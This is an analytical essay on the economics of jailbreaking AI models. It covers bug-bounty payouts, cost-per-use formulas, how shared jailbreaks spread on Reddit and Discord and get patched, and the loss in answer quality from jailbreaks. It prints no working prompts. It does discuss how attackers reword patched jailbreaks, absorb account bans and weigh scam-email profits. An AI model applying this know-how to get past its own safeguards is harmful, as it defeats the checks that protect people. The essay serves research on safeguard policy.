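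Bounty hunters who find nothing work for free. If Anthropic had paid its full $35,000 for the one high-risk flaw in the final version of its classifiers, even though that flaw wasn't universal, the average across the 1,736 hours that all participants spent would have been about $20 an hour. Smaller awards for lesser finds could have raised that average. Someone who earned $25,000 for a universal jailbreak after 27 hours would have made more than $900 an hour. A bounty programme is therefore a bit like a tournament in which a few people may do very well and the others donate most of their labour to the company, though some of them presumably enjoy it or learn something useful.

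Anthropic can also waste money on participants who join but do little testing. Cunningham and colleagues did not count participants whose requests the classifiers rarely blocked, because those people might have joined for reasons other than testing. Anthropic also replaced participants' credits with a special form of free access, partly to prevent misuse.

Competition sponsors get a longer-lasting benefit than a single fix, because Gray Swan reuses attacks from its 19 public competitions to test new models, so one payment to a contestant can help with many later tests. Its largest competition, in autumn 2026, had $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI for prompt injection rather than jailbreaks proper. This suggests that these companies now see prompt injection as the more urgent problem, or at least the one that contests can help with most.

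### What the bounties offer

Anthropic first offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, with up to $15,000 for invited testers who could get past safeguards it had not yet released (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for a test of new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That programme ended on 18 May 2025, and four days later the company announced that participants would move to one for Claude Opus 4. The four universal jailbreaks in the first row of the table above probably came at least partly from the $25,000 programme, since those classifiers also guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

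OpenAI has run similar programmes for biology. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions with a single jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) repeated these terms, with testing starting that September. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had the same top prize but only five questions. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent.

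| Programme | Period | Top payment | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, unreleased safeguards | from August 2024 | $15,000 | High-risk fields, including weapons and cyber |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | to 18 May 2025 | $25,000 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Anthropic, ongoing programme | open in 2026 | $35,000 | Biology |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | from July 2026 | None stated at launch | Cyber |
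| OpenAI, GPT-5 | from September 2025 | $25,000 | Biology and chemistry |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | from April 2026 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Biology |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | from July 2026 | $50,000 | Biology |

Anthropic launched the Fable 5 programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles bounties for many companies, after the US government lifted its restrictions on the model. Quartz (2026) reported both the plan and the company's work on its severity scale.

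Anthropic's ongoing programme lets participants say they took part, but they need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI makes participants sign a confidentiality agreement and asks for their name, affiliation and experience before admitting them. A finder who accepts these terms gives up the public attention that motivates many hobbyists, so the payment has to compensate for that as well as for the work.

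When a company pays only the first finder, as OpenAI did for the top prizes for GPT-5 and at first for GPT-5.5, the second person to find a universal jailbreak may get little or nothing. This rule encourages quick reports but makes starting a long search riskier. It also leaves the second finder with a working jailbreak that they can't legally sell at the advertised price.

Companies pay more for the best software flaws than for jailbreaks. OpenAI's top bounty for a software flaw rose to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is over three times its maximum for a jailbreak. Someone who can find both software flaws and jailbreaks might reasonably spend their time on software, although the largest payment is reserved for exceptional finds and most reports would earn much less.

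### Do bounties draw finders away from illegal sale?

There seems to be no direct evidence either way. Answering the question would require knowing what bounty hunters would otherwise have done with the jailbreaks they found, or seeing whether fewer jailbreaks went on sale after a bounty rose. We can still work out part of the answer from the incentives.

Let $B$ be the bounty and $q$ the chance that the company accepts the find and pays. An illicit seller with $n$ customers, each paying $p$ a month, earns money for the $t$ months until the jailbreak stops working. Ignoring the seller's other costs, a finder who cares only about money would prefer the bounty if

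$$qB > p \, n \, t$$

Suppose a $35,000 bounty is certain to be paid, and illicit customers would pay $100 a month for the same jailbreak. If the provider blocks the jailbreak after three weeks, about as long as Anthropic took with the technique that Amazon's researchers reported, the seller would need roughly 500 customers to match the bounty. If it lasted eight months, like one of the early ChatGPT jailbreaks, the seller would need only about 45. The $100 price is illustrative, but the comparison suggests that fast patching can do as much as a generous bounty to make legal sale attractive. The risk of arrest and the difficulty of finding customers also favour the bounty. A low probability of the bounty being paid, $q$, favours the illicit sale.

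A bigger problem is that the bounties mostly aren't for what criminals want to buy. The published sums are largely for universal jailbreaks in biology, whereas fraudsters want convincing messages and thieves want malware. The Fable 5 programme does concern cyber jailbreaks, but Anthropic puts fraud and scams that involve no malware outside the scope of its cyber classifiers. Someone who finds a reliable way to make a model write scam messages can't earn $35,000 by reporting it under the biology programme. The bounty is probably the best offer for a biological jailbreak, since there are few buyers and selling to one would be extremely dangerous.

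The admission rules favor people who were unlikely to sell jailbreaks illegally anyway, since an anonymous forum seller would hardly want to give OpenAI a name and affiliation. The bounties probably attract mainly security professionals, students and hobbyists, who would otherwise have published their finds, kept them private or done other paid work. Attracting them still helps the provider, because a published jailbreak can reach far more people than one that a single seller guards.

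Finders also have legal buyers besides Anthropic. 0DIN, a bounty programme that collects jailbreaks for many models, says it already had 11 for Fable 5 when one researcher's jailbreak made headlines. It is hard to say whether the programme kept any of the 11 from criminals without knowing how severe they were or what their finders earned. But if several people can independently find jailbreaks for the same model, paying one of them doesn't stop the others from selling theirs.

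The market for software exploits shows how far illicit or secretive buyers can outbid a vendor. Zerodium, a broker that resold exploits to governments, publicly offered up to $2.5 million in 2019 for a way into Android phones that needed no action by the owner. There seems to be no comparable public price list for jailbreaks, and they probably don't sell for anything similar. A phone exploit can give a government access to a particular person's messages, which it may have no other way to get. A jailbreak gives the buyer a model's help, but a weaker model or a skilled employee can often provide similar help. Jailbreak bounties in the tens of thousands of dollars may therefore be more competitive with the illicit price than software bounties are, though this is a guess.

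### Does published research subsidise offenders?

When researchers publish a working jailbreak, they have already done the work of finding it and offenders can copy it for free, so publication in effect subsidizes offenders. The first of the UK institute's two timings illustrates how much this helps, since an expert who started from a public flaw needed 10 minutes. FAR.AI likewise reports that some of the jailbreaks that worked in its tests used already public ingredients that a person could find in about 15 minutes.

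Neither example shows that researchers in particular are to blame. Hobbyists publish jailbreaks too, and offenders can use those just as well. To estimate the subsidy from research, we would need to know how much of the public material came from researchers and how soon somebody else would have published the same thing. Automated search may find a jailbreak for the weakest model for only $24 in model use, which suggests that one more published example saves an offender very little. But that figure assumes tools that draw on years of public work, and the cost would presumably be much higher without it.

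The usual reply is that reporting the flaw privately first gives the provider time to fix it. The UK institute works this way with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible public disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. But its own bounty rules forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even ones it has fixed. These positions may be consistent, because variants of a fixed jailbreak may still work, and the original may still work on another company's model. The argument for disclosing software flaws therefore doesn't automatically apply to jailbreaks.

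Reporting a jailbreak to the provider before publishing it also helps only if the provider acts. DeepSeek's new model was vulnerable to a jailbreak that had been public since its previous model, so another few weeks' notice might have changed nothing. Keeping the jailbreak secret would also have been a poor substitute for fixing it. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence, and that other companies already use those defences. Publishing test results can put pressure on the companies that don't, but offenders can also use a ranking of models by how cheaply they break to choose which to try first.

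Publishing a jailbreak probably saves offenders little when the model is weakly defended, because they can already jailbreak it cheaply, and probably helps them only briefly when the model is well defended and its provider patches quickly. The saving could be large when the jailbreak is expensive to discover and slow to fix. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating for jailbreaks with no near-term fix, and researchers have the strongest reason to withhold the details of these. Publishing only the hours, the cost and the type of request would still let outsiders compare providers without giving offenders the method.

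## When is a jailbreak worth its cost to the user?

Jailbreaking makes sense only if the output is worth more than it costs to get and there isn't an easier way to get something almost as good. The cost model below uses hypothetical numbers, though its discovery cost of $700 is about what the UK institute's 7 expert hours would cost at $100 an hour.

### A simple cost model

The earlier formula for per-use cost, $D/N + c$, combined failed attempts and replaced accounts in $c$. Separating them, and writing $F$ for the discovery cost, gives

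$$C = \frac{F}{N} + \frac{a}{k} + \frac{h}{p}$$

where

- $N$ is the number of successful uses, by everybody, before the provider blocks the jailbreak
- $a$ is the price of a replacement account, and $k$ is the number of successful uses a person gets from an account before a ban
- $h$ is the cost of one attempt, including the user's time, and $p$ is the chance that it succeeds (not the monthly price that $p$ stood for in the bounty comparison).

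If attempts are independent, a user needs an average of $1/p$ attempts per success, so each success costs $h/p$ on average. *TRACE* (2026), which tests models with multi-turn conversations, also calculates the cost of a successful jailbreak by dividing the average effort by the success rate.

Many tests report only the success rate, which leaves out $h$. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that this counts a jailbreak that works on the first query the same as one that uses up the tester's whole budget. The paper's alternative score takes off at most 20% for a slow success, and a failure that uses many queries scores no worse than one that uses few. That may be fine for ranking attacks, but somebody who pays for every attempt needs a measure closer to $h/p$.

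The assumption that attempts are independent can be badly wrong. A 50% success rate might mean that every request works half the time, or that half of all requests always work and the others never do. In the second case, a user who needs one particular answer will either get it on the first attempt or never get it, no matter how many times they retry.

A person who cares only about the result should use the jailbreak if

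$$v - C > u$$

where $v$ is the value of the output and $u$ is what they would gain from the best alternative, after paying for it. Suppose an output is worth $10 and a jailbreak costs $1.27 per use. That looks like a bargain, but if a free model with no safeguards would produce something worth $9.50, the jailbreak leaves the user 77 cents worse off.

### Bans matter more when people share

If $F$ = $700, $a$ = $4, $k$ = 20, $h$ = $0.50 and $p$ = 0.5, a jailbreak that its finder keeps private and uses ten times before a patch costs $71.20 per use, of which $70 is discovery. If people share it and use it 10,000 times in total, each use costs $1.27, made up of 7 cents for discovery, 20 cents for accounts and $1 for attempts.

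| Assumption changed | Private, 10 uses | Shared, 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | $71.20 | $1.27 |
| The patch comes after half as many uses | $141.20 | $1.34 |
| The provider bans each account after 2 uses instead of 20 | $73.00 | $3.07 |
| Attempts succeed 10% of the time instead of 50% | $75.20 | $5.27 |

A faster patch nearly doubles the cost for the private user but adds only 7 cents for people who share. Faster bans and more failed attempts hardly affect the private user but multiply the cost for everyone else. So a provider worried mainly about a few secretive experts should want to patch quickly and make discovery expensive, while one facing thousands of people with the same copied text would get more from faster bans and from making each attempt less likely to work. This comparison doesn't cover how well providers can do any of this in practice.

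The table probably understates the effect of making attempts fail, because failed attempts can get people banned too. Suppose the provider closes an account after $m$ attempts of any kind. Then $k = mp$, and the cost of accounts and attempts together becomes

$$\frac{a/m + h}{p}$$

With $m$ = 40, this matches the original example. If the chance of success falls from 50% to 10%, an account yields 4 successful uses instead of 20, and the shared cost rises to $6.07 rather than $5.27.

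Sharing a jailbreak can offset large differences in discovery cost. FAR.AI's estimate for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 is $58, while a rough lower bound for the final version of Anthropic's classifiers is $58,000. If one person used the Grok jailbreak ten times, and 10,000 people each used the Anthropic one once, the cost per use would be $7.00 in both cases, with the other assumptions unchanged. The $58,000 jailbreak would still be much less likely to exist, because somebody has to spend the money before anyone can share the result.

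The formula is also limited because $F/N$ is an average that most users never pay. In the shared example, the finder has spent $700, and somebody who copies the jailbreak spends $1.20 per use. People's use of a known jailbreak therefore depends only on the cost of accounts and attempts, plus the price if someone is selling it. Someone deciding whether to look for a new one has to weigh $F$ against what they expect to get back.

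### When jailbreaking becomes a commodity

Discovery stops being much of a barrier when $F/N$ is small beside the other two terms, which means

$$N \gg \frac{F}{a/k + h/p}$$

In the worked example, the right-hand side is about 583. After 583 uses, the discovery cost is half the total cost per use, and after about 5,800 it is a tenth of what users spend on accounts and attempts. Beyond that, making the jailbreak harder to find has little effect on the average cost. Doubling $F$ to $1,400 in the shared case would add 7 cents per use, and so would halving $N$, because the discovery cost per use is $F/N$.

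This condition is necessary for jailbreaking to become a commodity, but it is not sufficient. A provider could make $F/N$ small by comparison just by making accounts very expensive, and each jailbreak would then be expensive too. $a/k + h/p$ also has to be low for someone without skill. An expert might spend 50 cents of time on an attempt that works half the time, which comes to $1 per success. A novice with the same text might spend $2 on an attempt that works one time in twenty, which comes to $40 per success. Both figures exclude the cost of replacing accounts.

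A wrapper service can reduce this skill gap, since its operator handles the accounts and the failed attempts.

### Wider sharing brings an earlier patch

So far we have treated $N$ as fixed, but sharing a jailbreak more widely tends to get it patched sooner. Whether wider sharing still lowers the average cost depends on what triggers the patch.

If one person uses a jailbreak daily for 240 days, about as long as one of the most durable early ChatGPT jailbreaks had been online, discovery costs $2.92 per use. If 1,000 people use it daily and the provider blocks it after three weeks, as Anthropic did with the technique reported by Amazon's researchers, they use it 21,000 times and discovery costs about 3 cents per use. Sharing it with that many people lowers the cost per use unless the provider blocks it within about six hours.

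If the provider always noticed a jailbreak after the same total number of uses, sharing it would not reduce the average cost per use. A thousand people would use up in an afternoon a jailbreak that could have lasted one person most of a year. This assumption might be roughly right for a provider with good automated monitoring, but it is clearly wrong for one that ignores public jailbreaks. Most cases are presumably somewhere in between.

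The finder's position is quite different from the group's. In the three-week example, the finder gets 21 uses instead of 240, so each use costs them $33 of their own $700 rather than $2.92.

Research on ordinary software provides some evidence for this effect. Ransbotham and Mitra, who studied attempts to exploit software flaws, argue that immediate public disclosure makes security services more vigilant and limits the volume of attacks. They add that attackers may then turn to people whom those services don't protect. With hosted models, attackers would instead turn to a different model. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* warns that they could "shop around" in this way.

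FAR.AI also expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely. Its testers therefore usually adapted published ideas instead of copying the text. This suggests that a patch often blocks a jailbreak's wording but leaves the underlying idea usable, so the user pays for a repair rather than a new search. If a repair costs $50, the private user with ten uses between patches pays $5 per use for it, compared with $70 for starting again. A quick patch that only blocks one wording may therefore cost a skilled user less than a slow one that blocks the whole approach. A user who can't make the repair loses access after either patch until somebody else does the work.

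### Jailbroken answers may be worse

A jailbreak can get an answer from a model but make that answer less useful. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss using maths and biology questions with known answers, which they made the models treat as forbidden. The loss is hard to measure with truly harmful requests, because grading a bomb design takes expertise and researchers often lack an unguarded version of the model for comparison.

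For Meta's Llama models, they did this through instructions or extra training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, so that the model's own safeguards would refuse them. The rewording might itself have made the problems harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only problems that the model could solve in that form. They then applied eight jailbreaks and calculated

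$$t = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

where $A_0$ is the model's original accuracy and $A_J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answered when jailbroken. Leaving out refusals keeps the quality of the answers separate from how often the jailbreak works.

The loss in accuracy, called the jailbreak tax, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. How often a jailbreak worked had no clear relationship to how much it reduced accuracy. In one problem, the jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation but arrived at 7 kilograms instead of the correct 20, and a user who couldn't check the answer would probably have believed it.

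Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks did not degrade larger Llama models less than smaller ones. More recent evidence from Anthropic researchers suggests that more capable models do lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it could reason for as long as possible. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and government testers, and for each one the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the best result. This is closer to what a determined user would do, so these figures are probably the better guide to current models, at least for skilled users.

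Most of the 28 jailbreaks included in the averages don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The automated technique that the UK institute announced in February 2026 does, and it reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. So the users best able to get past the safeguards may also lose the least performance.

Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder tasks. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. Small errors could add up to a loss this large. If a jailbreak made each step of a ten-step task fail an extra 7.7% of the time, the whole task would succeed less than half as often. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes the loss as disappearing when models become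 more capable, which seems too strong given the agent result.

In the cost model, the tax reduces $v$ by an amount that depends on whether the user can recognise a wrong answer. Someone who can is able to discard it and try again. With a 33.1% loss, this raises the cost of each good answer in the shared example from $1.27 to about $1.90, which is annoying but not prohibitive. Someone who can't may act on the wrong answer, and could lose far more than the cost of the jailbreak. Readers of erotic fiction can judge the result at once, so the tax should matter very little to them. It probably matters most to a novice attempting something technical, who also has the most to gain from a model's help.

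The tax also has to be large enough to make an alternative more attractive. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning outperformed a non-jailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. A user choosing between those two would pick the jailbroken Opus if the jailbreak was cheap enough.

### Is a scam email worth a jailbreak?

Researchers estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT could write a personalised scam email for $0.00064, and that a person would cost $0.15 to $0.45. The human estimate assumed 5 to 15 minutes of work at $1.80 an hour, the lowest call-centre wage they could find after adjusting for inflation. The model was about 230 to 700 times cheaper. Including offices, training and managers would have raised the human cost further. Human raters also found emails from newer models much more convincing than those from older ones.

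But the $0.00064 was only the price of running the model. It left out the time spent getting past the safeguards, the failed attempts and any lost accounts. In the shared example above, these bring the cost of a successful use to $1.27, which is more than the human labour cost. If a fraudster needed a separate jailbroken reply for every email, hiring a low-paid person would be cheaper.

A fraudster can often use one reply on many victims. Suppose one recipient in 2,000 sends $500, and banks stop half of those payments. The average gain is 12.5 cents per email. If every email needed its own $1.27 reply, the fraudster would lose more than a dollar on each one. If one reply provides the wording for 1,000 emails, its cost falls to about an eighth of a cent per email, and the jailbreak is easily worth it. Personalised fraud is harder to make profitable this way because each victim needs different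 text.

People with a modest computer can now run open-weight models that write good emails, so the alternative to a jailbroken model is often another model rather than a call-centre worker. Providers have also strengthened some safeguards since 2023, although mostly for topics other than fraud. Models can now carry out long tasks as agents, so one successful jailbreak may produce something worth much more than an email. The 2023 estimate is still good evidence that writing had become very cheap, but it is little help in judging whether a jailbreak is worthwhile today.

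### Why workable attacks go unused

If a jailbreak costs about a dollar per use, why don't criminals use one for everything it could help with? Security researchers have faced a similar puzzle about ordinary hacking. Florêncio and Herley (2011) noted in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that about 20% of people used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet the estimated share of users whose accounts were hijacked each year was below 5%.

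Their answer is that a mass attacker needs to make a profit on average, not just from the best victims. Knowing a dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. In simplified form, the attack pays only if

$$(1-s)\sum_i q_i G_i > E$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that person $i$ falls for it, $G_i$ is what the attacker would gain from them, $s$ is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud anyway, and $E$ is the cost of the whole attack. Attackers also compete, so one who finally gets into an account may find that others have already emptied it.

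A jailbreak mainly reduces the part of $E$ spent on writing or technical work. It doesn't help a fraudster get money past a bank's checks, and it may do little to help find people worth defrauding. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that attackers need either costs that scale well or an efficient way to find viable targets, and that without either, many technically possible attacks are uneconomic. If writing made up 5% of a fraudster's costs, even a free and perfect jailbreak could cut those costs by at most 5%, though better writing might also persuade more victims. Jailbreaks are most likely to change attacks where skilled labour was the main expense.

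Another reason is that criminals may not bother to replace something that already works. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) starts from the observation that mass attackers on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws listed in public databases. In the model, developing a new exploit has a large fixed cost, while continuing with an old one costs almost nothing. The attacker therefore waits until patches have made the old exploit unprofitable. The wait is longer when a new exploit is expensive to develop, and shorter when it would open up many machines that the old one can't reach.

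They tested this with attack records from more than a million computers protected by the security company Symantec, covering up to three years. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. Attackers also generally used only one exploit for each version of a program. The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where one exploit's code was essentially a rearrangement of the other's. The second exploit had taken almost no work to make, so this exception fits the theory rather well.

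There is good evidence that attackers reuse old exploits for a long time, but weaker evidence for why. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations. For example, the few people with the skill to write exploits may have no time to write more. The data also couldn't link attacks to individual attackers, and the basic regressions explained only about 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked, even with all the controls.

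Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on jailbreaks. By the same reasoning, offenders would stick with one jailbreak, or one weakly guarded model, until it fails. They would have to switch more often than the attackers in Symantec's data, because the provider of a hosted model can cut everyone off at once. But they would have little reason to collect extra jailbreaks. FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. To an offender who needs only one, the difference between 63 and 18 matters much less than that between one and none. The extras become useful after a patch, if the patch doesn't block them too.

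This reasoning applies best to attackers motivated by money. Florêncio and Herley exclude those motivated by curiosity, revenge or fame, as well as those pursuing one particular target, so their model doesn't apply well to hobbyists or spies. Allodi and colleagues allow an attacker's revenue to include admiration on hacker forums. An attacker who wants admiration gains almost none from a jailbreak that everyone already has, and so has a good reason to look for a new one while the old one still works.

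## Why do people give jailbreaks away?

A finder who publishes a jailbreak gives up the chance to sell it and may soon be unable to use it. People still published more than a thousand in 2023 alone. Many of them had little use for the forbidden output, so they lost little. Because providers were slow to patch that year, publishing also hardly shortened the time a jailbreak worked. Finders lose more by publishing when patches come quickly, and by 2026 at least one prominent finder had become more cautious about it.

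### From first post to patch

Shen and colleagues compiled the fullest record of free sharing. They gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord servers, websites that collect prompts, and existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags that users had given their own posts. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed with one another.

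To find out which jailbreaks derived from others, the researchers compared every text with every other and grouped the close matches. They call the 131 resulting groups "communities", but "families" is clearer because the members are texts, not people. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine members. These small families appeared on average in two sources, from two accounts, over 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days.

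Shen and colleagues suggest that effective jailbreaks spread while the others vanish, which is plausible, but their own tests support it only weakly. On the March 2023 version of ChatGPT's model, jailbreaks from the large families succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a sample of the rest. Being early or visible may have helped a jailbreak spread about as much as working well did.

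The earliest of the large families began with a post on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. About a month later, variants began appearing on other Reddit forums and on Discord. Readers of such posts often discussed whether the text worked, which gave the person who posted it free testing. Others posted reworded versions, and 39 accounts eventually shared jailbreaks from this family. Jailbreaks usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after a family's first appearance on Reddit or Discord. Some users then packaged a jailbreak with a model so that visitors didn't have to copy the text, which was an early step towards the paid services. The earliest family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI had patched it.

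From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected each month. Until then, Reddit and Discord had supplied at least 62%. Some of this shift may reflect a change in what people called a jailbreak, rather than people moving to websites. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) re-examined 2,674 distinct entries that the same project had marked as jailbreaks, and confirmed only 938 as universal in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. They had excluded 1,036 others, all from one website, as single-purpose role-plays, often long stories meant to produce explicit content. The websites' share may therefore have grown partly because of demand for erotic fiction, while people who shared general-purpose jailbreaks may have stayed on Reddit and Discord.

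A few people did most of the sustained work. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted them to newer models. But there is little sign that jailbreaks became much more sophisticated overall. They got longer, especially in months when OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT, yet longer ones were not significantly more successful. The limit on complexity that Creo and colleagues reported also held over time and in specialist communities. Their measure is crude, but both results would make sense if most revisions only restored jailbreaks that a patch had broken.

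### How long a shared jailbreak lasts

Shen and colleagues tested shared jailbreaks on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, which was then the main model behind ChatGPT. They asked 30 questions on each of 13 forbidden topics, using 55 jailbreaks from the large families and 129 from the rest.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best | Other jailbreaks, average | Other jailbreaks, best |
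|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Shared jailbreaks worked almost as well in June as in March, but most of them later stopped working at once. How long one lasted therefore depended mainly on when it was posted. A good one from January worked for about ten months, while an equally good one from October worked for only a few weeks. The tests used fixed versions of the model, though, so their results would not reflect any filters that OpenAI added to the ChatGPT website between releases.

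After November, a typical copied jailbreak made the model less likely to answer. The model answered 41.6% of the questions when asked plainly, about four times as many as with an average text from the large families. The plain figure is this high because the topics included legal and financial advice, which the model seldom refused. With one of the blocked texts attached, the model refused even simple arithmetic, which suggests that OpenAI had found a way to recognise the texts themselves. Someone who copied a once-popular jailbreak that winter might therefore have thought the model was stricter than it was.

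Less popular texts survived the patch slightly better, and three of them still worked more than 80% of the time. Obscurity may have protected them, but Shen and colleagues chose the two sets of texts differently, and three texts are too few to show whether it did.

The patch also worked better against the exact wording of the jailbreaks than against the ideas behind them. Fewer than ten alterations were usually enough to find a version that outperformed the blocked original, and altering the best texts raised the top success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Sharing is especially valuable after a patch because once one person repairs a jailbreak, everyone else can copy it.

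Piet and colleagues used votes from JailbreakChat, a website that is no longer maintained, to simulate which jailbreaks people might have used each day. Visitors to the site could vote for jailbreaks that worked and against those that didn't. The researchers recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site, dating from February to December 2023, and kept 76 universal jailbreaks. Half of the simulated users were novices, who picked jailbreaks in proportion to their net votes, and half were experienced users, who picked them in proportion to how quickly they were gaining net votes.

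The top jailbreaks changed gradually over the ten months. To measure the change, Piet and colleagues combined the simulated choices with about 900 jailbreaks from Shen's collection and trained a detector on the first month. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months, so more than 94% of the later jailbreaks were still similar enough to the early ones for the detector to catch them.

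This is good evidence that people's choices changed slowly, but much weaker evidence of how long a jailbreak stayed useful. A vote counts until the voter changes it, so a jailbreak that has stopped working can remain near the top for months. Piet and colleagues also discarded each jailbreak's history before the day its votes peaked, which suits testing detectors but rules out measuring a full lifetime. According to Shen and colleagues, the site stopped updating after May 2023. If so, people who voted in the autumn were mostly choosing from an old list, which partly explains the slow change. Many of the jailbreaks on that list probably didn't work in November.

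All of these measurements describe models from 2023, which had no strong classifiers. The most recent counts come from the bounty programme 0DIN, which in June 2026 reported 130 working jailbreaks for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. If 0DIN ran the same collection against each model, the number that worked fell by 30% from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and by about 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. Many of these jailbreaks may never have been public, so they could have lasted longer than shared ones.

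How long a shared jailbreak keeps working now seems to depend mostly on the provider. Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 took three weeks, while an old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's newer model.

### What people were sharing in 2025

For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) built a system to collect jailbreaks and similar attacks as people posted them. Every hour, it checked Reddit, Discord, the code-sharing site GitHub, X and security forums. It first searched for 127 terms associated with attacks on language models, then used a language model to judge whether each post was relevant. The system found 352 candidates between January and May 2025, and 198 remained after the researchers removed unreadable files and near-duplicates.

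| Where the system found the prompt | Number | Share | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% |
| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% |

Gasmi and colleagues describe the Discord prompts as "first-seen" there, and argue that people develop jailbreaks on Discord before the prompts reach slower platforms. That fits the order in which the 2023 families spread. But the study was a snapshot that did not follow prompts between platforms, so some of the 85 could have started elsewhere. The shares also depend on which servers and forums the programs watched.

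The researchers rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tried the rewritten prompts on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts produced clearly harmful content. The models refused 52.9% and gave ambiguous or partial answers to 44.9%. The rate of clearly harmful content was lowest for GPT-4.5, at 0.6%, and highest for Claude 4 Sonnet, at 4.1%.

Shared jailbreaks had probably become much less reliable since early 2023, but the difference between the 68.5% from that time and the 2.0% doesn't show that they had become almost worthless, because the two figures measure different things. Shen and colleagues mostly tested texts that had already proved popular, exactly as written. Gasmi and colleagues averaged over every prompt and every rewriting, and some of the rewritings presumably broke prompts that had worked. An actual user would keep whatever worked and drop the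 rest.

*PrompTrend* also reports success rates of 11.3% for lower-risk prompts and 16.9% for higher-risk ones, as grouped by its own risk score. If the overall rate of 2.0% counted the same thing, it would fall between those two figures. The higher figures come from 22,152 tests, exactly a ninth of the total, so they may count an attempt as successful if it worked on at least one of the nine models. The paper doesn't say so, however, and the 2.0% is safer as a rate for a single attempt on a single model.

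At that rate, if attempts were independent, a user would need an average of 50 attempts per success. At the earlier cost model's 50 cents per attempt, each success would cost $25, not counting any account bans, even though the jailbreak was free. Free sharing spares people who copy a jailbreak most of the cost of discovering it, but by 2025 discovery may no longer have been the main cost. The newest models in the study date from May 2025, so today's rates could be quite different.

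### Publishing or keeping it secret

Suppose a day's use of a jailbreak is worth $w$ to its finder. It would last $T_s$ days if kept secret and $T_p$ days if published, and publishing brings other benefits worth $R$. Ignoring any chance to sell it, a self-interested finder should publish if

$$R > w\,(T_s - T_p)$$

In the earlier example, a jailbreak lasts 240 days if kept secret and 21 if published, so a finder who publishes it gives up 219 days of use. A hobbyist with no interest in the output loses nothing. Someone who uses it to read fiction and values that at 50 cents a day loses about $110, and a fraudster who makes an extra $100 a day loses almost $22,000. For most of 2023, though, the secret and public lifetimes, $T_s$ and $T_p$, were probably similar, because public jailbreaks kept working until the November release. Even heavy users had little to lose by posting their jailbreaks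 then, apart from any advantage over competitors.

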